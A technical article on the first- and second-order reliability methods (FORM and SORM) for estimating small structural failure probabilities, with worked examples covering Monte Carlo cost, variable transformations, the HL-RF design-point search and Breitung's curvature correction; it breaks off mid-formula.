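# First- and Second-Order Reliability Methods as a Precedent for Approximating Small Failure Probabilities

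## Small failure probabilities and the cost of counting failures

The first-order and second-order reliability methods (FORM and SORM) estimate the probability that a structure will fail. Structural engineers developed them from the 1970s on for cases where that probability is very small, such as one in a million, and where checking whether a given combination of loads and materials leads to failure requires running a slow computer model. Both methods replace counting failures with a geometric approximation. They look for the most likely combination of loads and material properties that causes failure, then approximate the boundary between safe and failed states around that point with a plane in FORM or a curved surface in SORM.

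Structural reliability, the field to which first- and second-order reliability methods belong, emerged in the mid-1970s, according to Sudret (2012), *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*. It is now used in civil, mechanical and aerospace engineering and provides the probabilistic basis for building codes such as the Eurocodes. Anyone trying to estimate the probability of a rare harm from an AI system faces the same difficulty the engineers did, so the engineers' experience is relevant outside their field.

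### A strength and a load

A steel hanger holds up part of a floor. The engineer doesn't know its exact strength R, because steel varies from batch to batch, or the largest load S it will ever have to carry, and so treats both as random. In this example, R is normally distributed with mean 53.75 kN and standard deviation 3 kN, and S is independent of R and normally distributed with mean 30 kN and standard deviation 4 kN. The hanger fails if S is at least as large as R.

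Engineers write this as a function of the uncertain inputs, G = R − S, and call it the limit-state function. It is positive when the hanger is safe and zero or negative when the hanger fails. The inputs where G = 0 form the limit-state surface, which here is the straight line R = S in the plane of strengths and loads. The inputs where G ≤ 0 form the failure domain, and the failure probability P is the probability that the real strength and load lie in it.

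For the hanger, P has an exact answer. The difference of two independent normal variables is again normal, so G has mean 53.75 − 30 = 23.75 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, hence standard deviation 5. Failure requires G to fall 23.75 below its mean, which is 4.75 standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

P = Φ(−4.75) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

The number 4.75 is the hanger's reliability index, β. Engineers often quote β rather than P, and design codes set their targets in terms of β. In *The Basic Reliability Problem*, Haukaas (2024) warns students against two common mistakes. The first is to read P as the area where the bell curves of R and S overlap. The second is to read P as 10 to the power −β, which is roughly right at β = 3 but a thousand times too large at β = 6, where P is about 10⁻⁹.

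"Failure" need not mean collapse. A floor that sags too far has failed in this vocabulary, and its limit-state function is the allowed displacement minus the displacement that the engineer's model predicts. At this point the easy arithmetic stops. In general

P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with G(x) ≤ 0,

where x collects all the uncertain inputs and f is their joint probability density. There may be dozens of inputs, and the integral then has dozens of dimensions. Worse, as Sudret points out, the region of integration is only implicit. No formula gives its outline. The engineer can pick a point x, run the model (often a finite-element model, which cuts the structure into small pieces and solves for the forces and movements in each) and see whether G comes out negative. One such run may take hours.

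### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws inputs at random from their distributions, runs the model on each draw, and reports the share of runs that fail.

Each run produces a 1 (failure) with probability P and a 0 otherwise, and such a variable has variance P(1−P). The average of N independent runs has the right mean, P, and variance P(1−P)/N. What matters for a small probability is the error relative to P itself, so divide the standard deviation by P. The result is the estimate's coefficient of variation:

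√(P(1−P)/N) / P = √((1−P)/(NP)).

A coefficient of variation of 10% requires N = 100(1−P)/P runs, or about 10⁸ for P = 10⁻⁶. Sudret gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² simulations. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same figure as the reason for avoiding plain sampling. At P = 10⁻⁶, 10⁸ runs produce about 100 failures, which is the number needed for 10% precision at any small P. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, cite a looser rule of thumb of at least ten failures, which reduces the number of runs to 10⁷ but raises the coefficient of variation to about 32%.

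At one hour per run, 10⁸ runs take about 11,400 years. A thousand computers in parallel would need more than eleven years for one design, and the runs would have to be repeated after a design change such as thickening a beam.

Monte Carlo sampling needs many samples, but the formula for its error contains neither the number of inputs nor the shape of the failure domain. The method therefore works equally well on a smooth problem with two inputs and an irregular one with two thousand. The accuracy of FORM and SORM depends on both the number of inputs and the shape of the domain.

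Perhaps the engineer doesn't need an estimate and would settle for a guarantee that P is below some limit. Suppose N runs produce no failure at all. If the true probability were P, the chance of such a clean record would be (1−P)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that P is below 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs that chance to be at most 5% when P = 10⁻⁶:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million.

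Doctors have a rule for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that when n is above 30 and none of n patients has had an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a given complication can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1%.

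Three million runs is far fewer than a hundred million, but a structure has a decent chance of getting through them without a failure only if it is much safer than claimed. If the true P is exactly 10⁻⁶, the chance of no failures in three million runs is only one in twenty. If the true P is 10⁻⁷, the chance is about 74%. After even one failure, the engineer has to do more runs.

### Good on average, wrong in the tail

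Engineers often run the slow model a few hundred times, fit a fast approximation (called a surrogate or meta-model) to the results, and then sample the approximation a hundred million times with little computation. They usually judge the fit by its average squared error over the inputs. This measure can miss errors in the failure domain, because it weights each region of inputs by its probability, and the failure domain has a probability of one in a million.

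In the hanger example, suppose an approximation of G is exact for every safe combination of strength and load but 10 kilonewtons too high for every failing one. Its mean squared error is 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴. Relative to G's variance of 25, that is four parts in a million, which most modellers would consider very small. But the approximation predicts failure only where the true G is below −10, which is 6.75 standard deviations from the mean, so it gives a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². The true probability, 10⁻⁶, is more than a hundred thousand times larger. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (Konakli and Sudret, 2016) makes the general point that a reliability estimate from an approximate model depends on how well that model reproduces the tails of the response.

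Li and Xiu also give cases where extra accuracy doesn't help at all. In one, the true G equals −1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, and only negative values count as failure, so P is 1/2. As they approximate G with polynomials of higher and higher degree, the mean squared error goes to zero. But the polynomials oscillate around zero on the safe half and are negative on about half of it, so the computed failure probability stays near 3/4 at every degree. The example is contrived, because the true function lies on the failure boundary for half of all inputs. If G crossed zero without staying there, the computed probability would converge to the right answer. In practice, though, the approximation always has finite degree, and the hanger example was not contrived.

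Errors in the assumed input distributions can distort a small failure probability, just as errors in the model can. Suppose the hanger's G follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails, instead of a normal one with the same mean and standard deviation. The failure probability rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of nearly 180, although the two cumulative curves differ by at most about 2.3 percentage points.

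### Cornell's index and the 1974 repair

Engineers in the 1960s seldom had enough data to determine a whole distribution, let alone its tail, but they did have means and standard deviations. According to Ditlevsen and Madsen's *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005), the idea of basing safety factors on those two numbers goes back at least to M. Mayer in 1926, but engineers did not take it up for decades, partly because the sources of uncertainty in a structure seemed too different to add together.

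Cornell (1969), in *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, proposed a code format that needs only means and measures of spread. He treated "professional" uncertainties, such as workmanship and simplified analysis, the same way as measured ones. His index is the mean of G divided by its standard deviation. If G is not linear, the engineer replaces it with its tangent at the mean values of the inputs and computes the mean and standard deviation from the tangent. This takes one evaluation of G and its slopes. For the hanger, the index is 23.75/5 = 4.75, which is exact.

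The hanger's failure condition can also be written as (R − S)³ ≤ 0, which describes the same failures because a cube has the same sign as the number itself. But the value of the new function at the mean is 23.75³, and its slope there is 3 × 23.75² times the old one, so Cornell's index becomes 23.75/(3 × 5) ≈ 1.58. The estimated failure probability rises from one in a million to almost 6%. Ditlevsen and Madsen, who give the cubing example, note that the factor of three stays the same however small the standard deviations become, so it is not just a linearization error that vanishes when the inputs vary little.

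Engineers write the same failure condition as R − S, ln(R/S) or 1 − S/R. Haukaas (2024), in *Invariance Problem*, computed Cornell's index for all three forms with the same means, standard deviations and correlation, and got 1.155, 0.920 and 1.134. These differences are mild at such high failure probabilities. For the hanger, the logarithmic form gives an index of about 4.03 instead of 4.75, which raises the implied failure probability by a factor of 27.

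We can't simply insist on the form R − S, because most real conditions can't be written that way. For example, the deflection at the free end of a cantilever beam is FL³/(3EI), where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of the cross-section. This is nonlinear in its inputs even in the simplest beam theory. Ditlevsen and Madsen don't think the flaw in Cornell's index did much harm at first. Code writers used the index to compare similar members under one fixed formula, and a consistent measure was enough for that. The flaw became a problem once people wanted to compare different kinds of structure.

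Ditlevsen and Lind both pointed out the flaw in 1972. Hasofer and Lind published a fix in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). They measured each input in standard deviations from its mean, which for the hanger gives r = (R − 53.75)/3 and s = (S − 30)/4. In these coordinates, the average hanger under the average load is at the origin, and the limit-state surface is the line 3r − 4s + 23.75 = 0. The distance from the origin to that line is 23.75/√(3² + 4²) = 4.75, the same as Cornell's index. Hasofer and Lind defined the reliability index as the shortest distance from the origin to the limit-state surface, whether the surface is flat or not.

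Cubing G, or taking logarithms, changes the function's values away from the surface but doesn't move the surface, so the distance stays the same. Engineers call the nearest point on the surface the design point, or the most probable failure point. For the hanger, it represents a strength 2.85 standard deviations below average and a load 3.8 standard deviations above average, both equal to 45.2 kilonewtons.

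FORM turns the distance into a probability. It first transforms the inputs, whatever their distributions, into independent standard normal variables. It then searches for the design point, replaces the surface there with its tangent plane, and takes P ≈ Φ(−β). This is exact when the surface is a plane, as with the hanger. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) attributes the method's status as a standard solution mainly to how little computation it needs.

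At each step of the FORM search, the engineer needs the value of G and its slope with respect to every input, which takes n + 1 model runs for n inputs if there are no shortcuts. The search usually takes few steps. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) reports one FORM calculation that settled on an index of 2.74 after six iterations and another that settled on 3.56 after seven. Seven steps take 77 runs with ten inputs and 357 with fifty. This count does not depend directly on P, so as long as the search stays this short, FORM needs about as many runs for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ as for one of 10⁻³, while Monte Carlo sampling needs a million times as many for the smaller probability.

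## Transforming the variables and finding the most probable failure point

The hanger's strength and load were independent and normal, so measuring each in standard deviations from its mean was enough to reach standard normal space. For most real inputs, FORM's first step, the change of variables, takes more work. Engineers often give loads a skewed distribution, a material's stiffness can't be negative, and high winds tend to come with high waves.

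### One variable at a time

For a single input x with cumulative distribution function F, the change of variables is

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)).

F(x) is the share of the distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ gives the standard normal value with the same share below it. The 99th percentile of x therefore becomes the 99th percentile of a standard normal variable, about 2.33, whatever the original distribution.

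If the hanger's load S is lognormal instead of normal, with the same mean (30 kN) and standard deviation (4 kN), then the logarithm of S is normal with mean ln 29.74 and standard deviation 0.1327, and the map becomes u = ln(S/29.74)/0.1327. A load of 50 kN, which was five standard deviations above the mean under the normal distribution, is now at u = 3.91, and the probability of exceeding it rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

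If the strength stays normal, the limit-state function in standard normal space is

G(u₁, u₂) = 53.75 + 3u₁ − 29.74 exp(0.1327u₂).

The limit-state surface is the straight line R = S in physical units but a curve in the plane of u₁ and u₂. Along this curve, u₁ changes by 1.3 per unit of u₂ near a load of 30 kN and by 2.15 near 48.6 kN, whereas the rate would be constant on a straight line. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the flat surface 7 − z₁ − 2z₂ = 0 becomes strongly nonlinear after the transformation because the two inputs have Gumbel and Weibull distributions and a strong negative dependence.

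The change of variables can also straighten the failure boundary. If the strength were lognormal too, the failure condition would be ln R − ln S ≤ 0, which is linear in u₁ and u₂, so FORM would be exact, with β = 4.10. The transformation never changes the failure probability, only the shape of the failure domain and therefore the accuracy of FORM's planar approximation.

### Inputs that depend on each other

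Applying the one-variable map to wind speed and wave height separately gives two normal variables that are still dependent. Two standard methods remove this dependence.

The Rosenblatt transformation takes the inputs in some order and maps each one through its distribution given those before it:

u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)), u₃ = Φ⁻¹(F₃(x₃ | x₁, x₂)), and so on.

With wind first, the second line finds the percentile of the observed wave height among wave heights at that wind speed. A ten-metre wave might be extreme on a calm day and ordinary in a hurricane, so it gets a large u₂ in the first case and a modest one in the second. This works because the percentile of each new variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever values the earlier variables took, and is therefore independent of them. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) sketches the proof.

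The transformation needs all of those conditional distributions, and engineers seldom have them. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that these distributions are often hard to compute even from a known joint distribution. Engineers more often have a distribution for each input and a table of correlations, which the Nataf transformation uses in three steps.

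1. Map each input separately, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), and assume that the z's are jointly normal.
2. Find the correlations between the z's that reproduce the known correlations between the x's. In general this means solving an integral equation numerically for each pair.
3. Remove the correlation. For two variables with correlation ρ₀, this is u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = (z₂ − ρ₀z₁)/√(1 − ρ₀²). For more variables, a Cholesky factorization of the correlation matrix does the same job.

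The correction in the second step is often small. In *Second-Order Reliability Formulations in DAKOTA/UQ*, Eldred and Bichon use a test problem with two lognormal variables that each have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. For these variables, the integral equation has a closed-form solution, ρ₀ = ln(1 + 0.3 × 0.5²)/ln(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.324.

The assumption in the first step matters much more and is easy to overlook. A copula is the joint distribution of the variables after each has been replaced by its percentile, and it describes how they depend on one another. Assuming that the z's are jointly normal means choosing the Gaussian copula. *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs* (2026) points out that the Nataf transformation is therefore as inflexible as the Gaussian copula.

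The inflexibility shows in the tail. Suppose the z's of two inputs have correlation 0.5, and the first input is above a level it exceeds only once in 100 cases. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that the second is also above its one-in-100 level is about 13%. The chance falls to 2.3% at the one-in-10,000 level and 0.45% at one in a million, and it approaches zero in the limit. Under a Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation parameter, it levels off at about 25%. At the one-in-a-million level, the two copulas therefore differ by a factor of more than fifty in how often both extremes occur together, and an engineer can't tell from a table of correlations which copula is right.

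The Rosenblatt transformation takes its tail from the conditional distributions and adds no assumption of its own. The user must therefore supply those distributions, even for quantities such as wave heights during a storm that nobody has yet measured. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) warns that using a Nataf-type transformation on inputs with the wrong kind of copula can cause "non-negligible errors". Once the user has named a copula, software can choose the transformation automatically. OpenTURNS, an open-source program for uncertainty analysis, uses Nataf for a Gaussian copula, a generalized Nataf for other elliptical copulas (such as the Student-t), and Rosenblatt for everything else, according to *Open TURNS* (2015).

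### The search for the design point

In standard normal space the probability density falls off with distance from the origin, equally in all directions. The most probable failure point is therefore the nearest one, and finding it is an optimization problem:

minimize ‖u‖ subject to G(u) = 0.

At the solution, the line from the origin meets the surface at a right angle, so u is parallel to the gradient ∇G, the vector of G's slopes.

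The classical algorithm carries the names of Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler, or HL-RF for short. Haukaas, in *FOSM & FORM*, derives it by repeated linearization. At the current point u, replace G by its tangent. The tangent equals zero on a plane, and the nearest point of a plane to the origin has a simple formula. Go there and repeat. In one line, the update is

u ← [∇G·u − G] ∇G / ‖∇G‖²,

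with G and ∇G evaluated at the old u. The computer model works in physical units, so each step also involves transforming u back to x, running the model there, and converting the slopes by the chain rule.

For the hanger with the lognormal load, the gradient is (3, −0.1327S), where S is the load at the current point. The search starts at the origin, where the strength is 53.75 kN and the load is 29.74 kN. There G = 24.01 and ∇G = (3, −3.95), whose squared length is 24.58. The bracket is 0 − 24.01, so the new point is −24.01/24.58 = −0.977 times the gradient, or (−2.93, 3.86).

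That step overshoots the failure boundary, since the load at the new point is 49.61 kN and the strength is only 44.96 kN, giving G = −4.66. The gradient has also changed, to (3, −6.59), because a step in u₂ increases the load more when the load is already high. Its squared length is 52.38, and ∇G·u − G = −34.19 + 4.66 = −29.53. The next point is −29.53/52.38 = −0.564 times the new gradient.

| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Strength (kN) | Load (kN) | G | ‖u‖ |
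|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 53.75 | 29.74 | 24.01 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.93 | 3.86 | 44.96 | 49.61 | −4.66 | 4.84 |
| 2 | −1.69 | 3.71 | 48.68 | 48.68 | −0.009 | 4.081 |
| 3 | −1.72 | 3.70 | 48.60 | 48.60 | −0.0001 | 4.079 |

Haukaas stops the search when G is close enough to zero relative to its starting value and u is close enough to parallel with the gradient. Three steps are plenty here. The reliability index is 4.08, and FORM gives a failure probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 22 times the value for the normal load with the same mean and standard deviation.

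### Ways for the search to fail

FFPACK's *First order reliability method*, the documentation of an open-source package, describes HL-RF as very effective in many situations but not certain to converge. Eldred and Bichon call it efficient "but occasionally unreliable". A small example shows why. Let

G = 3 + u₂²/4 − u₁.

The limit-state surface is a parabola that bends away from the origin, and its nearest point is (3, 0). HL-RF reaches this point in one step from the origin. If it starts at a point with u₂ = 0.1, the next values of u₂ are −0.15, 0.22, −0.33 and 0.48, and the iterates eventually alternate between (2, 1.155) and (2, −1.155) indefinitely. Neither point is on the surface, and both are 2.31 from the origin, while the correct distance is 3.

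This happens because each step multiplies a small sideways error by −1.5, which is minus the distance, 3, times the curvature of the surface, 0.5. The error grows whenever the distance times the curvature is above 1. Rarer failures have more distant design points, so less curvature is enough to cause this. Gong and Yi (2011), in *A robust iterative algorithm for structural reliability analysis*, also attribute the problem to a surface that is highly nonlinear at the design point, and they propose controlling the step length. In the example, taking only half of each step shrinks the sideways error to about a quarter each time. The rule on Haukaas's slides tries a full step first, then a half, then a quarter, until the step is good enough. Eldred and Bichon's software at Sandia National Laboratories uses general-purpose optimizers with convergence proofs.

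Shorter steps don't help when the gradient jumps. In *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses*, Barbato and Conte (2006) studied a steel frame under slowly increasing sideways load. The two random inputs were the maximum load and the yield force, and failure meant a roof displacement above 42.5 mm. With a common steel model, in which the material switches abruptly from elastic to plastic behaviour, the limit-state surface consists of straight pieces, and the design point lies at a corner between two of them. An improved version of HL-RF ran for about ten iterations and then cycled endlessly through the same three points. Two commercial-grade optimizers had the same trouble.

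Barbato and Conte then rounded off the corner in the steel model. HL-RF converged in seven iterations with a gentle rounding and in eleven with a sharper one. Rounding changes the structure slightly, and FORM gave failure probabilities of 0.925 and 0.907 for the two rounded versions, compared with an exact 0.910 for the original. These probabilities are far too high for a real building because Barbato and Conte chose an unrealistically low threshold to put the design point on the corner. In this frame, only thresholds between 42.22 and 43.07 mm put it there. A large structure with many yielding parts has many more corners where a design point could fall, but we can't infer from this frame how often that happens.

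Numerical noise causes similar problems. Engineers who can't differentiate their model analytically estimate each slope from two runs, dividing the change in G by a small change h in the input. In the hanger, the slope with respect to u₁ is 3 kN per unit. If the model's output carries an error of up to 0.01 kN and h is 0.001, the estimated slope can be wrong by 20. With h = 0.1 it is wrong by at most 0.2, but a step that large blurs any real curvature. Roy (2019), in *Efficient reliability analysis of concrete structures*, found pronounced noise in finite-element models of reinforced-concrete beams that fail in shear, and a much smoother response in beams that fail in bending. An engineer may not know beforehand which way a beam will fail. Roy notes that exact slopes would avoid the problem, but they require changes deep inside the finite-element program, which few programs offer. Roy's thesis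 instead improves a method that searches outward from the origin along many random directions and needs no gradient.

Inputs with hard limits cause a third numerical problem. If x can't exceed 10, then F(10) = 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. *Strategies for finding the design point under bounded random variables* (Beck and Ávila da S., 2016) shows that the map to standard normal space can collapse when the search pushes such a variable past its limit.

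All of these failures leave signs, such as a search that never settles or an infinite number in the output. The search can also converge to the wrong point without any such sign. Suppose a component can fail in two ways, the first when u₁ reaches 3.5 and the second when u₂ reaches 3. Let G be the smaller of 3.5 − u₁ and 6 − 2u₂. At the origin the first expression is smaller, so HL-RF follows its slope and arrives at (3.5, 0) in one step. There G is zero and u is parallel to the gradient, so both of Haukaas's stopping conditions hold and the search returns β = 3.5. The nearest failure point is (0, 3), at a distance of 3, so FORM gives too small a failure probability.

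Even a search from the mean, the most natural starting point, can find the wrong design point, as Betz shows with a test problem in *Multiple design points*, a developer's note for a reliability program. Ansys' *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)*, part of the manual for a commercial engineering package, requires a unique design point and a smooth, continuous limit-state function. But the user can't check uniqueness without exploring the surface, which the search was meant to avoid. Restarting the search from several points helps but offers no guarantee. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) proves that a genetic algorithm for finding the global minimum converges under certain conditions. Methods of this type keep a population of trial points, so they generally need many more model runs than a gradient search.

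### What the design point tells the designer

Dividing the design point by its distance from the origin gives a vector of length 1, α = u*/β, whose entries are called sensitivity factors. Their squares sum to 1, so engineers read each square as the share of the failure risk that comes from one variable. For the hanger with both inputs normal, α = (−0.6, 0.8), and the load accounts for 64% of the risk. With the lognormal load, α = (−0.42, 0.91), and the load's share rises to 82%. The entries also measure how β responds to a change in the design. In the lognormal case, raising the mean strength by one standard deviation, 3 kN, raises β by about 0.42.

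The search produces these factors with no extra computation, even in large problems where nobody could guess which variables matter most. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies HL-RF to a soil slope whose cohesion (the strength of soil under no pressure) and friction angle vary from place to place. Variations in cohesion account for 86% of the squared distance to the design point. At that point, cohesion is 14% below its mean on average and 28% below it in a weak zone under the slope's face, while the friction angle stays close to its mean. An engineer who could afford more soil tests would therefore use them to measure cohesion.

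When inputs depend on each other, this interpretation of α is less reliable, because α describes the u's and not the physical variables. With the Rosenblatt transformation, the u's depend on which of the n! possible orders the engineer uses for the n inputs. Every order preserves the failure probability exactly, but different orders curve the failure surface differently, so FORM can give different answers.

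*Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations* (Meinen and Steenbergen, 2025) measures how much this matters for systems that fail when any component fails. One motivating case is a flood defence, which can have 500 components and 1,000 variables, with different experts assessing different parts. The usual procedure is to run FORM on each component and then combine the results, using the sensitivity factors to estimate how strongly the components' failures are correlated.

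Their first example has two identical components, each of which fails when 8X₁ + 2X₂ falls below 1, where X₁ and X₂ are exponential variables with correlation 0.5. Under a Gaussian copula, FORM gives each component a failure probability of 0.098 for either order of the variables. But the sensitivity factors are (0.992, 0.128) in one order and (0.795, 0.606) in the other, so the share of X₁, given by its squared factor, drops from 98% to 63%. Under a Frank copula, another common model of dependence, the failure probability also changes with the order, from 0.102 to 0.114. Monte Carlo sampling gives 0.087, so the difference of 0.012 between the orders is nearly as large as the 0.015 error of the more accurate one.

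The worst results came from transforming the variables in a different order for each component. Meinen and Steenbergen let the two components share the same X₁ and X₂, so that they always fail together and the system is as likely to fail as one component. The procedure reproduced this when both components used the same order. Under the Gaussian copula, where the order makes no difference to a single component, using different orders produced mismatched sensitivity factors. These implied a correlation of 0.866 between the components instead of 1, and gave a system failure probability of 0.133 instead of 0.098. Under the Frank copula, mixing the orders gave 0.156, almost 80% above the sampled value.

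The second example is closer to practice. Each component has a normal resistance and two loading variables, one Gumbel and one lognormal, joined by a Frank copula. Meinen and Steenbergen varied the number of components up to ten, the failure probability of each component from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, and which variables the components shared. Switching every component from one order to the other changed the system's failure probability by 10% to 30% in most cases, and by more in a few. For one type of system, the relative difference grew as they added components, so it might be larger for a real flood defence.

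Raising a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ by 30% lowers β only from 4.26 to 4.21, far less than switching the load from a normal to a lognormal distribution does. In this second example, the order of the variables mattered less than FORM's other simplifications. Meinen and Steenbergen consider deviations of 10% or 20% acceptable in engineering and suggest a closer look at those above 30%. They recommend that everyone on a project agree on the order beforehand and write it down.

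## The tangent-plane and curvature formulas

Once the search has found the design point, FORM needs no more model runs, because the estimate Φ(−β) follows from the geometry of standard normal space. SORM uses the same geometry but also requires the curvature of the limit-state surface at the design point.

### The tangent plane

The joint density of n independent standard normal variables is

(2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2),

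which depends on u only through its distance from the origin. We can therefore turn the coordinate axes any way we like, and the coordinates along the new axes will again be independent standard normal variables. FORM points the first new axis, y₁, at the design point, which then has coordinates (β, 0, …, 0).

The line from the origin meets the surface at a right angle there, so the tangent plane is perpendicular to the y₁ axis and has the equation y₁ = β. FORM treats everything beyond this plane as failed and everything in front of it as safe. Only y₁ then matters, and

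P ≈ Pr(y₁ ≥ β) = 1 − Φ(β) = Φ(−β).

For the hanger with the lognormal load, y₁ = −0.42u₁ + 0.91u₂, where the coefficients are the sensitivity factors. Lower strength and higher load both increase y₁, and FORM treats the hanger as failed whenever y₁ exceeds 4.08.

### Why the neighbourhood of one point can be enough

The tangent plane touches the curved failure surface at the design point but may be far from it elsewhere. This gap matters little when β is large, because nearly all failures then occur close to the design point.

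Moving outward from distance β by δ multiplies the normal density by exp(−βδ − δ²/2). At β = 3, moving a third of a unit cuts the density to 35% of its value. The average failing sample lies only 0.28 beyond a plane at distance 3, and only 0.16 beyond a plane at distance 6.

The density falls more slowly along the tangent plane than perpendicular to it. At a distance t from the design point along the plane, the density is its value at the design point multiplied by exp(−t²/2), whatever β is, so failing samples spread about one unit in each direction along the plane. Seen from the origin, one unit covers an angle of about 18° at β = 3 and 9° at β = 6, so the part of the surface that matters covers a smaller angle as β increases.

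More distant parts of the surface lose importance quickly too. Planes at distances 3 and 4 cut off probabilities of 1.35 × 10⁻³ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 43. Doubling both distances, to 6 and 8, raises the ratio to 1.6 million.

This argument holds only if the number of variables, n, stays fixed as β grows. Each extra variable adds a direction in which samples can spread, so a typical failing sample lies about √(n−1) from the design point. For a hundred variables, that is farther than the design point usually is from the origin.

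### Breitung's curvature correction

Slight curvature matters even close to the design point. At a sideways distance t from that point, a surface with curvature κ lies κt²/2 from its tangent plane. With κ = 0.2 and t = 1, the gap is only 0.1, but at β = 3 the density drops by 26% across it.

To account for this, SORM turns the remaining axes within the tangent plane until they line up with the principal directions, in which the surface's bending separates into one curvature per axis. Near the design point the surface is then approximately

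y₁ = β + ½(κ₂y₂² + … + κₙyₙ²).

Write v for the part after β. For given values of y₂ to yₙ, failure requires y₁ to exceed β + v, which has probability Φ(−β − v). The failure probability is the average of this over all the sideways variables:

P ≈ E[Φ(−β − v)].

Far out in the tail, the normal probability falls almost exponentially, at a rate close to β, so Φ(−β − v) ≈ Φ(−β) exp(−βv). The exponential splits into one factor for each direction, and the average of each factor is

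∫ (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−yᵢ²/2) exp(−βκᵢyᵢ²/2) dyᵢ = (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

because the integrand is an unnormalized bell curve with variance 1/(1 + βκᵢ). Multiplying the factors together gives

P ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

Breitung (1984), in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals*, derived this formula by asymptotic analysis. The formula is a Laplace approximation, which replaces the logarithm of an integrand near its peak with a quadratic and integrates the resulting bell curve. Breitung and Hohenbichler (1989), in *Asymptotic approximations for multivariate integrals with an application to multinormal probabilities*, describe their more general expansions as extending a 1964 result by Ruben that covered only domains with flat boundaries.

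Other fields have arrived at the same approximation. Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, identify it with sharp large deviation theory in mathematics and with the instanton method with one-loop corrections in physics. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) derives formulas for power grids from large deviation theory and finds that they match FORM and SORM when the inputs are normally distributed.

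Consider a problem with two variables in which failure occurs when

u₁ ≥ 3 + 0.1u₂².

The design point is (3, 0), so β = 3, and the curvature is κ = 0.2. FORM gives Φ(−3) = 1.35 × 10⁻³. Breitung's formula divides this by √(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 1.265 and gives 1.07 × 10⁻³. The exact value is the average of Φ(−3 − 0.1u₂²) over u₂, which is about 1.04 × 10⁻³ by numerical integration. FORM's estimate is therefore 29% too high, and Breitung's is 2.3% too high.

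Breitung's formula is exact only in the limit β → ∞, with each product βκᵢ held fixed. This limit corresponds to enlarging the whole surface around the origin, since doubling its size doubles β and halves each curvature κᵢ. Doubling the parabola's size changes the failure condition to u₁ ≥ 6 + 0.05u₂². The error of Breitung's formula drops from 2.3% to 0.6%, but FORM's error drops only from 29% to 27%. FORM's error never falls below 26%, however far we enlarge the parabola, because the factor √1.6 that FORM omits stays the same. Breitung makes this contrast in the abstract, warning that linear approximations may leave large relative errors.

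Sources differ on the sign of κ, so combining their formulas can cause errors. Mansour and Olsson (2016), in *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, count curvature as positive when the surface bends toward the origin, and so write 1 − βκ. Putting the parabola's κ = 0.2 into their version without changing its sign would give 2.13 × 10⁻³, twice the right answer.

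### Refinements for moderate β

Structures with β around 3 are a long way from infinity, and engineers have improved the formula for them. The derivation above assumed that the normal tail falls at rate β. The exact rate at β is φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. At β = 3 this is 0.00443/0.00135 = 3.28. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's refinement of 1988 puts the exact rate into the product:

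P ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + κᵢ φ(β)/Φ(−β))^(−1/2).

For the parabola this gives 1.05 × 10⁻³, an error of 0.5%. The ratio φ(β)/Φ(−β) approaches β as β grows, so the refined formula has the same limit as Breitung's. Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, credit the refined formula to Köylüoğlu and Nielsen, who published a version in 1994. FFPACK's *Second order reliability method* prints Φ(β) instead of Φ(−β) in the ratio. Taken literally, that would make the ratio 0.004 at β = 3 and remove almost all of the correction.

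Tvedt avoided approximating the tail at all. If the surface is exactly a paraboloid, the average E[Φ(−β − v)] over n−1 variables reduces to an integral over a single variable. One way to write it is

P = ½ − (1/π) ∫₀^∞ Im[exp(iβt − t²/2) ∏ (1 − iκᵢt)^(−1/2)] dt/t,

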